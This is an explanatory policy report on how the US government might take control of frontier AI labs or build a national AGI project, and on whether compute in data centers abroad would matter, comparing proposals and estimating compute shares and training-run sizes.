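# Government AGI projects, the nationalization of AI labs, and the compute built in partner states

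## What a government AGI project is and how a state can take over a lab

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A government AGI project is a state-led or state-controlled programme to build such a system with pooled staff, money and computing power. In the United States, private companies currently do this work. Those that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs.

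A government that wants to lead AGI development could found its own lab and compete with existing labs for staff and chips, or it could take over one or more of them. A takeover, in the broad sense, is any step that gives the government control of a lab, whether by buying shares, passing a statute or seizing assets. Nationalization is a narrower term for moving ownership of the company or its assets to the state. Under soft nationalization, the private owners keep the company while the state gains more control over it through contracts, rules, vetoes and minority stakes.

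### Why compute has an address

A modern AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, which are set by training. The developer gives the model some text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the guess would have been better. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a capable model. In later stages, the developer has the model attempt each of a set of tasks many times and adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Running the finished model for users is called inference. It uses the weights to compute an answer to each request but doesn't change them.

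Training and inference both need compute, meaning chips and the data centers that house and power them, but they need it arranged differently. During the main training run, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, so developers prefer one very large site or a few sites with fast links. Inference is easier to split up because each request occupies only a few chips, so a company can serve its users from many places. The later stages of training fall somewhere between, because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which is a form of inference.

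A model's weights are easy to copy and move. Labs mostly keep the size of their models secret, but a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes. That fits on a drive sold in shops, and an ordinary commercial line of ten gigabits per second could carry it across a border in about half an hour. The original would stay in place, and anyone with the copy and enough chips could run the model.

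A data center has to stay where it is. Workers could ship the chips elsewhere, given time and an export licence, but not the substation or the cooling plant, and the chips cannot run without power and cooling. The building also has a landlord and a power supplier, and the government of the country where it stands, the host state, can send inspectors or cut off the electricity. American firms own, rent or have reserved large amounts of compute outside the United States, and the host state for each of those sites is another country.

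### From a contract to a state laboratory

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases, export controls and security vetoes, and that by this measure it is already under way. He thinks a seizure, which is what people tend to picture, is unlikely in most democracies. His measure is loose, because most American arms makers would count as partly nationalized, but he is right that a state has many ways to control a company before it owns one.

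The lightest form of state control is a contract. A government that buys a lab's services can attach conditions and threaten to buy elsewhere. The lab can also refuse, as Anthropic did in early 2026 when it fell out publicly with the Pentagon over the limits it sets on military use of its models. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can remove that freedom with a priority order, which requires a company to accept orders for the national defense and fill them ahead of its other work. In March 2020, Trump invoked the Act to order General Motors to build ventilators. Neither a contract nor a priority order changes who owns the company.

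A state can take a minority stake in a company, as the Trump administration did in 2025 when it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. The stake gives the government little say, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, though Intel still warned investors that having a state shareholder might cause it difficulties under foreign rules. A state can also hold a veto share, which gives it control with almost no ownership. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, Washington approved the purchase on condition that it receive a "golden share", a single share that lets the president block certain decisions, including moving the headquarters and shifting production out of the country. That share has almost no financial value but gives the government more control than its 10% of Intel does, which is a reason not to judge a proposed stake by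 its percentage alone.

Majority ownership lets the state choose the board, and through the board the managers. The Treasury owned about 60% of the new General Motors after the 2009 bankruptcy, and sold its last shares in 2013. While the Treasury held its majority, GM was still a company, with contracts, debts and other shareholders that the government could not simply ignore.

The strongest form of state control is a single state-run project. In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the US Army owned the sites and plants, and firms such as DuPont ran some of them under contract. The United States has no such project for AI so far. The Genesis Mission of November 2025 comes closest in rhetoric. In the executive order that began it, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan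 Project". But the mission aims to speed up scientific research with AI, and it does not take over any lab. An AGI project on the Manhattan model exists only in several longer proposals.

### The American debate in 2026

Public ownership of AI entered American politics mainly as a question about who gets the money. In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders then announced a plan for the public to own half of the largest AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked to see him. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, report that Altman told Sanders he too wanted the public to hold equity but could not support 50%. Sanders's staff explained that the figure was meant to give the public decision-making power. Because the two men differ on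 that point, a compromise at 20% or 30% might not satisfy either.

Trump took up the idea within days, telling reporters on 5 June that the government might take stakes in AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates. Trump spoke of a partnership with the American public but did not say how large the stakes would be or whether they would carry voting rights.

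Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports that the bill would levy a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. The president would nominate, and the Senate confirm, a seven-member commission to manage the shares and vote them "to block decisions that hurt the American people". Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion. A 5% annual dividend would come to about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American, which matches the payment he promises.

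Most of the bill's $7 trillion would have to come from firms other than Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion, and half of the two together is about $0.9 trillion. The Trusted Professional, a newsletter for accountants, lists AI data centers and computing infrastructure among the activities that count towards the threshold, so the tax would fall on the companies that own the computers as well as those that train the models.

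It is less clear whether half the shares would give the commission control. With exactly 50% of the votes, it could block any measure that needs a majority, but it could not pass one if all the other shareholders voted against it. The public's stake also depends on how companies hand over the stock. A firm with 100 shares outstanding would have to issue 100 new ones to give the public half; if it issued only 50, the public would own a third.

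Sanders says that taxpayers would lose nothing even if the AI boom collapsed. They would pay nothing for the shares, but they could still lose on the dividend. OpenAI and Anthropic both lose money, so a fund that owes 5% a year on their shares may have to sell some of them, along with their votes, to pay it. Critics also point to Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites with approval but which holds no more than 10% of any public company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

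Altman's own figure, 5%, came out in July. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes "conceptual" talks in which OpenAI executives suggested that each leading American developer put 5% of its equity into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends to residents. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $43 billion at its valuation at the time. It was unclear whether Google, Meta or Anthropic would join, and people familiar with the talks thought the arrangement might need an act of Congress. Officials also disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund. By early December, there were no reports of a signed deal.

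A stake of this kind would give the state money but very little power, which is what Kalash wants. He proposes that a separate fund hold any public shares, with capped or suspended voting rights, because a government that is a company's shareholder and customer as well as its regulator has reasons to treat it leniently. He also suspects that the labs find such a stake attractive, since a few per cent of equity may cost them less than an antitrust case.

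Meanwhile the administration was exercising control over AI labs without owning a stake in them. In early June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains that under the order, the National Security Agency tests new models against a secret benchmark and developers take part voluntarily. The wider relationship may have been less voluntary. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* reports that a government order that month led to the suspension of access to Anthropic's most advanced models, including Fable 5, until 1 July, and that the administration also delayed the global release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A 5% stake would not have given the government the power to do either.

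The autumn brought new institutions, but the labs' ownership did not change. In late September the heads of leading AI companies came to the White House and agreed to a voluntary accord on internal controls, external audits and regular discussion of safety standards. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI) under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among the force's members and reports that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

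The Super Intelligence Force is a task force that coordinates policy, not a laboratory. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role, which makes the deadline 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its reported charter includes the question of whether labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. Such a requirement would fall far short of a takeover. The Justice Department has since set up a companion body to coordinate cases against people who misuse AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes this body as the department's main contact with the Force.

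Very little of this is law. The Defense Production Act is a statute, and the executive orders direct federal agencies until a president revokes them. The Intel and US Steel deals are complete, but neither company is a frontier lab. The White House accord is a promise, the 5% stake has only been discussed in talks, and the 50% stake is a bill that Roll Call (2026) judged unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) refers to Democratic majorities newly elected in November, but the bill lapses with the old Congress in January, and Trump can veto it if Sanders reintroduces it.

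All of these measures, enacted or not, apply to American companies. If one of the stronger ones led to the government owning a lab outright, the shares would change hands under American law, and the weights could be on a government server the same day. But the lab may also run its models in data centers in the Gulf, Europe or Asia that rely on another country's power grid and are subject to its courts. The lab may even be renting them from a local company that never agreed to have the US government as a customer. It is less clear what would happen to those machines.

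## What the proposals say about where the computers are

Most of the debate over an American AGI project is about who should control the labs, and the location of the computers comes up in passing, if at all. Two of the longer proposals call for putting the project's computers in the United States, though one would also allow them in a close ally's territory. Neither includes a plan for the data centers that American firms already use abroad.

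### Aschenbrenner's objection to the Gulf

The best-known proposal is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Aschenbrenner (2024) published soon after leaving his job as a researcher at OpenAI. He predicts a government project more than he designs one. In *IV. The Project*, he writes that within a few years "the USG will be at the helm" and the leading labs will merge "voluntarily". The quotation marks around "voluntarily" are his, and suggest that the labs won't have much choice.

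He discusses location in the chapter on data centers, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. A cluster is a large group of chips wired together to work on one job, and he thinks the clusters companies are planning now may train and run AGI. He wants them "in America (or close democratic allies)". The words in brackets would allow a site in Britain or Japan. He wants to exclude Middle Eastern autocracies, which he says were offering companies abundant power and giant clusters in the hope of gaining a say over AGI.

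Situational Awareness gives several reasons for not building the data centers in the Gulf. Thieves could copy the weights there and perhaps pass them to China. The host government could seize the data center and run AGI itself once the race became tense. It might not need to, since the possibility alone would give it leverage over the US government, much as oil producers had in the 1970s.

He is less worried about chip factories being abroad. He compares making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and keeping the AGI data center abroad to having "the literal nukes be built and stored abroad". He would even prefer to put new factories in Japan and South Korea, because construction goes better there than in the United States.

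All this assumes that the United States can supply the electricity. Aschenbrenner imagines a 100-gigawatt cluster by the end of the decade, which would use about a fifth of current American generation, and proposes to run it on natural gas. He estimates that this would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months, and about $100 billion of power plants, which builders could finish in about two years. He concludes that the barriers to building at home, climate commitments and slow permits, are "entirely self-made".

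Power plants have been harder to build than Aschenbrenner suggested. Dubach's 2026 review of his forecasts, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits him with seeing early that power would be the main constraint. But the wait for large gas turbines has reached six years, manufacturers have sold their output through 2027, and faster permitting doesn't shorten the wait. New gas plants in the Gulf need turbines too, so the shortage alone isn't a reason for companies to build there instead, but a host country with spare generating capacity now has more to offer than he allowed.

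### The Gladstone plan for a new American site

The most detailed plan is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year and toured a working data center with former special forces operators. They write that superintelligence, a step beyond AGI where AI is significantly more capable than people at all tasks, must be "built by, secured in, and controlled from America".

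One proposal is a partnership between the government and the labs. The Department of Energy would probably supervise it, the labs would do the technical work, and private investors would earn a return on any models the project could sell safely. The data centers would be on undeveloped land far from cities, "for example in Middle America", and vetted contractors would staff them. Distance from towns makes a site harder to watch or infiltrate and reduces harm to bystanders if someone attacks it.

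The plan rules out most existing data centers in the United States as well as those abroad. Harris and Harris want the project to meet Security Level 5, a published standard for AI systems that the best-resourced spy agencies would treat as a top target. The standard calls for isolated networks, constant inspection of devices, and protection against side-channel attacks, which read a computer's secrets from physical traces such as power use or radio emissions. Some of the protection must be designed into the building, with the servers set well back from the walls. Harris and Harris report that several teams have looked into upgrading existing data centers to this level and have so far concluded that it can't be done.

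They also doubt that the project could spread its main cluster over several campuses. Intelligence specialists told them the links between campuses would be too exposed, even over private fiber between American states. A link under the Atlantic would presumably be more exposed. If they are right on both points, the government could acquire every data center a lab uses, at home and abroad, and still have nowhere to do its main training run.

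These are big claims, and outsiders can't easily check them because the sources are mostly anonymous and Harris and Harris have blacked out many of the technical details. The finding about upgrades is also preliminary, and they describe a fallback that softens it. If the US government saw the need for a project only shortly before superintelligence arrived, it would have no time to build new sites and would have to upgrade the ones it had. The existing data centers, and which countries they are in, would then matter a great deal.

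The lack of a plan for foreign sites is most awkward for inference. Harris and Harris hope that if a rival stole the weights, the United States could still get more out of the same model by running it on more chips. Data centers in partner states would add to that advantage. But Harris and Harris also warn that a rival with access to the machines doing inference could watch what the government used its model for, or interfere with it. They don't say whether the extra computing power from a data center in Abu Dhabi would justify that risk. Their report mentions foreign clusters mainly in a researcher's complaint that one lab's chief executive would build them under totalitarian governments.

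Harris and Harris give allies a part in their plan, but not as hosts of the computers. They would work with the Dutch, Japanese and German governments to protect the chip supply chain from spies and saboteurs, and would share the benefits of superintelligence with allies, partly to keep them on the American side.

### Proposals that leave the location open

The idea became an official recommendation in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The commission asked for funding and multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and top priority for their supplies, but it didn't specify where the companies' computers should be. A cloud company with a federal contract could have data centers on several continents, though the comparison with the Manhattan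 Project may suggest secret sites like those in New Mexico and Tennessee.

The theory of soft nationalization, which dates from the same year, predicts that as officials' worries grow, they will choose from about thirteen groups of measures, ranging from reporting rules and security clearances to seats on the board. Several concern compute. The government could ration it, require permits for it, take over "some or all major compute clusters", or stop foreign developers from using computers in the United States. No measure specifically covers American labs using computers in foreign countries.

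That omission matters for one of the legal routes to a project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to national defense. Read literally, the Act might let the government reserve so much compute for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would be close to nationalization without any change of ownership. Experts disagree about whether it would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. It would also require that labs couldn't train elsewhere, and a lab with a large cluster in another country might keep training there unless the order applied to that cluster.

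The public-ownership plans of 2026 concern shares in companies. Sanders's bill would give the public an interest in whatever the companies own, in any country, without needing to list the data centers. That interest wouldn't include buildings the companies rent, and the bill's reported terms give host governments no role.

| Proposal | Form of control | Location assumed | Sites abroad | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
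| Aschenbrenner | Government leads; labs merge | United States or a close democratic ally | Rejects clusters in Middle Eastern autocracies | Can host clusters and make chips |
| US-China Commission | Programme funded by Congress | Not stated | Not mentioned | No stated role |
| Soft nationalization | Growing control through rules, contracts and stakes | Not stated | No specific measure | Possible alliance, left for later study |
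| Harris and Harris | Public-private partnership supervised by the Energy Department | New sites in the American interior | No plan | Protect chip supply and share benefits |
| Sanders's bill | Public owns half the stock | None needed | Included only so far as the company owns them | No role in the reported terms |

### Whether an allied country would be safe enough

The arguments for putting the computers in the United States are easiest to accept when the alternative is a Gulf monarchy, and harder to judge when it is a well-guarded site in Norway or Japan. Aschenbrenner's rule would permit such a site, but the Gladstone plan would not.

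Much of the espionage described in both proposals has nothing to do with data centers. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single new idea can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. They can have that conversation in a San Francisco café wherever the chips are. Aschenbrenner complains that the labs guard their secrets so badly that China's leading AGI labs will in effect be "in San Francisco and London". Harris and Harris think that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Their evidence is mostly private testimony, but if even a weaker version of the claim is true, locating the labs in America has not kept their secrets safe so far.

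A thief who can get near the machines has more ways to steal the model's weights. Harris and Harris watched hackers work out the structure of a small AI model solely from the power its hardware drew. Copying a trillion weights would be much harder, and Harris and Harris's case that some states can do it is redacted. The standard defenses are to shield the machines, keep them away from the walls, inspect equipment and vet staff, and a builder could do all of this in Norway.

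The builder couldn't control the site's surroundings. The host state decides who may dig next to the site, and its security service may have a legal right to enter. The host may also want the weights for itself, since allies spy on each other. An allied site could therefore be well protected against China and still be exposed to the ally. This might be tolerable if the project planned to share its model with that ally anyway, but it would be a serious objection if the project meant to keep the model to itself.

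Guards are even less useful against seizure, because the host country's army could overpower them. The United States can discourage seizure through treaties and trade, and can leave the host less to gain by keeping the weights encrypted and ready to erase, but it cannot make seizure impossible. Washington has stored nuclear bombs in allied European countries since the 1950s, with American troops guarding them, although Aschenbrenner uses the comparison with nuclear weapons to show how reckless it would be to depend on another country in this way.

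That arrangement has mostly held. One of its worst moments came during the attempted coup of July 2016, when Turkey cut the outside power to Incirlik air base, where American bombs are widely believed to be stored, and the base ran on generators for about a week. Stored bombs still work after a power cut, but a data center that draws a gigawatt, enough by Harris and Harris's figures for more than half a million American homes, stops working unless it has its own power plant. The fuel for that plant may arrive through the host's pipeline, so the host can gain leverage over the project without entering the data center by force.

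Harris and Harris want the project's leaders to be able to halt development at once if they find a serious security breach or signs that they can't control the system. A company in California can stop a training run in another country remotely, as long as the connection works and the local staff don't interfere. Keeping a site running against the host country's wishes is much harder. The president can order an American utility to supply power to a data center, at least if the courts agree, but he can't give that order to a Norwegian one. A friendly parliament might also refuse to let the project run cyberattacks from its territory, for fear of retaliation.

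The case for keeping computers in the United States is therefore strongest for work that the government couldn't risk having interrupted, such as the main training run or military use in a crisis. Ordinary inference can move to another site if a host country becomes uncooperative. But a model's weights are no safer from theft during inference than during training, because each site that runs the model needs a working copy of them. A government that trained its best model in Kansas and served it from ten countries would have ten more places to protect.

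### The case for and against a single project

This matters only if there is a single national project, and many people think there shouldn't be one. The argument for one is partly about security. A lab that spends a year on protection may lose to a competitor that doesn't, so labs have little reason to invest enough in security. A single project could concentrate the money on one well-protected site. Harris and Harris add that a secure lead over China would leave more time to learn how to control the technology before anyone had to use it.

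Opponents of a takeover reply that competition put American labs ahead. They argue that several companies trying different methods are more likely to find a good one than a single agency is, and that officials are poor at making the fast decisions the work demands. Harris and Harris heard much the same from energy, defense and security specialists, including some inside the government, so they would leave daily operations to the private side. Some frontier labs are also parts of companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and separating them from the rest of the business would be slow and expensive.

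Harris and Harris doubt that Washington could pay for the whole project. They expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. They would offer investors a share of the profits to keep them interested. An investor who feared a takeover on worse terms might stop funding the lab, or might ask it to build its next data center outside the United States. A plan to bring AGI under American control could therefore push some of the compute abroad before it took effect.

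A project could also give a few people too much power. Harris and Harris concede that a political appointee in charge of a superintelligence might hold more power than any leader in history. They answer that the head of a private lab would be in the same position with less public oversight. They propose joint approval of major decisions, protection for whistleblowers, and direct contact between the overseers and the technical staff. These rules are sensible, but they would restrain a president only if Congress and the courts enforced them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* also warns that a project without enough caution and security could itself damage national security.

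*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that talk of an unavoidable race helps bring the race about. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears's argument that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to humanity because they treated them as matters of national defense. On this view, announcing that all AGI work was moving to guarded American sites would prompt other governments to start their own projects.

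Harris and Harris think China is already racing, and cite a one-trillion-yuan investment in AI infrastructure, which they put at about $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices. This is weak evidence of a crash programme, because by their own figures American cloud companies were about to spend more than that in a single year, most of it on AI. The critics' argument is also incomplete, because avoiding a national project wouldn't stop private companies from racing. Supporters of soft nationalization take a middle position, arguing that the government can impose security rules and restrict dangerous uses without owning anything, and can tighten its control later if that isn't enough.

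Another proposal is to bring in other countries as partners. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author presents as work in progress, first considers whether such a project is a good idea, and then what form it should take. Partners who helped pay for the project would probably ask to host some of the computers, so it might be hard to keep them all in the United States.

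## Counting the compute abroad and testing whether a project needs it

Whether partner states should host some of a project's computers depends on how much compute is already abroad and whether the project could do without it. No public source directly gives the amount abroad. Many of the best numbers come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, but its counts measure different things and leave gaps.

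### How to make the inventory

Compute is easiest to count in blocks that each serve one customer, since a single campus can serve several. For each block, the planner records who owns the chips, who operates the building, who pays to use it and which country it is in. The owner, operator and customer are often different parties. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that belongs to its competitor xAI. A government that took over xAI would acquire those chips with a tenant already using them, while one that took over Anthropic would acquire at most a right to use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so an inventory sorted only by owner would show almost nothing for either.

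The planner also has to separate compute that is running from compute that is under construction or only announced. Chips that a company has paid for may not be running yet. Epoch AI counts chips in H100 equivalents, which express a chip's speed as a multiple of the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million were operating, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one.

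Announced sites need a bigger discount. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, searched for AI sites among 9,946 data centers worldwide. Where they found no direct evidence of AI chips, they relied on signs such as liquid cooling and densely packed racks. They scaled down each planned site according to how likely it was to be running by a given year. This leaves about 13 gigawatts (GW) outside the United States, including China, in 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, lists very large announced sites totaling almost 24 GW in just six countries, including the UAE, India and South Korea. Xie and colleagues probably miss plans that companies haven't disclosed, but a planner who counted every announced site in full could easily expect twice as much foreign compute as will exist.

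### How much is in America and how much is elsewhere

The United States hosts about three quarters of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that in March 2025 it had around 75% of the total performance of known AI supercomputers, and China around 15%. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) gives almost the same figures for 2025 and puts the European Union below 5%. Xie and colleagues measure electrical capacity instead of performance. They put the US share at 67% in 2024 and project that it will rise to 73% in 2030.

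The choice of unit makes a large difference for China because its chips use more electricity for the same work. Europe 2031 puts China's share at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100 equivalents. The definition of an AI data center matters too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues know of no major concentration of AI chips operating in South Korea, while Xie and colleagues, who include mixed-use buildings, place it among the three countries whose AI sites used the most electricity in 2024.

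Counting compute by owner gives a different result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone about 25%. Those chips could be in any country. The Chinese share, just over 5%, excludes smuggled chips and any foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent.

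| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance by location, March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | About 10% |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | AI compute by location, 2025 | About 75% | 14% | About 11% |
| Xie and colleagues | Power capacity by location, 2030, including planned sites | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| Europe 2031 | Power capacity by region, forecast for 2031 | Just under 70% | About 15% | About 16% |
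| Epoch AI | Computing power by owner, end of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | Not comparable |

Of these counts, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) comes closest to showing how much of the compute outside the United States is under American control. It reviews 775 data center projects outside the United States that companies had announced by late 2024. American operators ran 27% of the AI projects but accounted for 56% of the investment in them. Their share of the investment may be higher, because the operator behind another quarter of it is unknown.

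A tenth of world compute lies outside the United States and China. If American firms also operate 56% of that, they run between 5% and 6% of the world total abroad. At the end of 2025 that would have been about 0.9 million H100 equivalents, roughly half of what OpenAI alone was using. This estimate is crude because it treats money promised to projects as chips in operation and leaves out any compute that American labs rent from local operators.

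A count of individual sites would be better, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered 44% of global AI compute in September 2026. The database has since grown to 99 sites, and Epoch AI's summary names only two foreign ones, both in Malaysia. That may reflect where its researchers have looked so far more than where the chips are.

### Why American firms build abroad

The usual explanation is electricity, and companies care more about how soon they can get it than about its price. In the Carnegie paper's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt (MW) American data center about $550 million over its life, out of a total value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of its electricity would cost less, about $441 million.

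But the United States is one of the fastest places to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project there takes 24 months from approval to first operation, compared with 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE is the fastest of the ten countries they compare, at 22 months. That estimate predates the war with Iran, in which drones struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. They calculate that a six-month delay, with higher building and insurance costs, would make the UAE less profitable than the United States. Speed can therefore explain some of the building in the Gulf but hardly any in Germany.

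The American advantage may not last, because it depends on developers installing gas turbines next to their data centers instead of waiting for a grid connection, and turbines are already scarce. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that some counties already have moratoriums. One more year of delay would drop the United States from second to fifth in the Carnegie ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

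Firms also build abroad to raise money and serve customers. The labs need outside capital, and Brookings describes how Gulf governments have used sovereign wealth to buy into AI infrastructure. Privacy and data laws in many countries require companies to process some data locally. Data centers close to users also respond faster, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this matters little for most uses of AI today. It would matter more for robots or live translation.

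Since 2025 the US government has encouraged building AI compute abroad. In January of that year the Biden administration capped exports of AI chips to most countries, but the Trump administration dropped the caps and in May announced large data center deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that the UAE deal includes a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In July Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, cloud services and models to foreign buyers.

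This is in tension with a plan to bring AGI development home, since each export puts more American compute under another government's jurisdiction. Egan tries to reconcile the two aims by keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while selling less powerful computing more widely. That works only if a project doesn't need the exported compute.

### From megawatts to a training run

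Companies usually announce a data center's size in megawatts, while researchers measure a training run by its number of arithmetic operations. To convert megawatts into operations, we can start with a site that has 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which draw about 200 MW. Each chip can do at most 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it is idle much of the time while data reaches it, so we assume it achieves 40% of that rate. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds.

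100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ operations

OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, provides a check on the chip figure. Epoch AI puts it at 824 MW and 1.02 million H100 equivalents, or about 1,240 per megawatt. At that ratio, a 200 MW site with 100,000 chips has the computing power of nearly 250,000 H100s, or about 2.5 H100s per chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the newer chip would perform about 4.9 × 10¹⁵.

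That is twice the figure in the example, because the example assumes 16-bit numbers, which are more precise and take about twice as long to process. A lab that could do the whole run in 8-bit would get nearly 2 × 10²⁷ operations from the same site. The 200 MW covers only the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, so using the power of the whole site would overestimate the compute.

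The largest training run with a published estimate in mid-2025 was xAI's Grok 3, at about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The 200 MW site could repeat it in about seven weeks. But Grok 3 is nearly two years old, and the leading labs have probably done larger runs since. Epoch AI has little data on those, but the largest runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest run today would take at least 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the site would need more than a year and a half to complete it.

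### How big a project could get

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the United States could do if it pooled its AI chips in one government-led project. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP a year, or about $122 billion today. The Apollo programme reached 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho find that spending at the Apollo rate for three years would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

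One way to test whether a project needs compute abroad is to project Nvidia's sales and count only the share that goes to the United States. This gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and an estimated training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, without any foreign sites. That is 500 times the estimate for Grok 3 and about two years ahead of the trend.

Berg and Ho also conclude that electricity wouldn't hold the project back. They calculate that the chips would need 7.4 GW, less than the 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity that developers already planned to install in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

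The 7.4 GW figure looks too low. At the Abilene ratio, 27 million H100 equivalents would draw about 22 GW before cooling, more than the computing equipment at all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database draws. Chips delivered in 2027 should be more efficient, but many of the 27 million would be older. Berg and Ho include the 40% utilization rate among their power assumptions. If they reduced the electricity in proportion, that would explain most of the gap, but it would understate the power needed, because chips still draw a good deal of power while waiting for data.

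Berg and Ho may have underestimated the number of chips, though. Epoch AI expected the world's AI computing power to roughly triple in 2026, as it had in 2025. If it does, and three quarters of it is still in the United States, the country will end 2026 with about 36 million H100 equivalents, well above their projection for the end of 2027.

### What a project would lose without the foreign sites

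The table below shows the domestic supply alone, then with the estimated American-run share of foreign sites added, and then all compute outside China. The last column is an upper limit, since no project could expect to get all of it. The 2025 row is based on an assumed 16 million H100 equivalents operating worldwide, and the 2030 row is based on the forecast by Xie and colleagues.

| | United States only | With American-run sites abroad | With everything outside China |
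|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, million H100 equivalents | 12.0 | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| 2030, gigawatts | 35.3 | 41.3 | 46.0 |

In 2025 the foreign sites would have added between 7% and 13% to the domestic supply of computing power. When that supply triples every year, it grows by that much in three to six weeks. By 2030 the foreign sites would add between 17% and 30%, and growth may be much slower by then. Europe 2031 projects that the power available for AI will be growing by 25% a year in 2031. If chips also became 40% more efficient each year, as Berg and Ho assume, the domestic supply would take three to six months to make up for the loss of the foreign sites. That delay would matter in a close race, but it would be modest for a project that controlled all the computing power at home.

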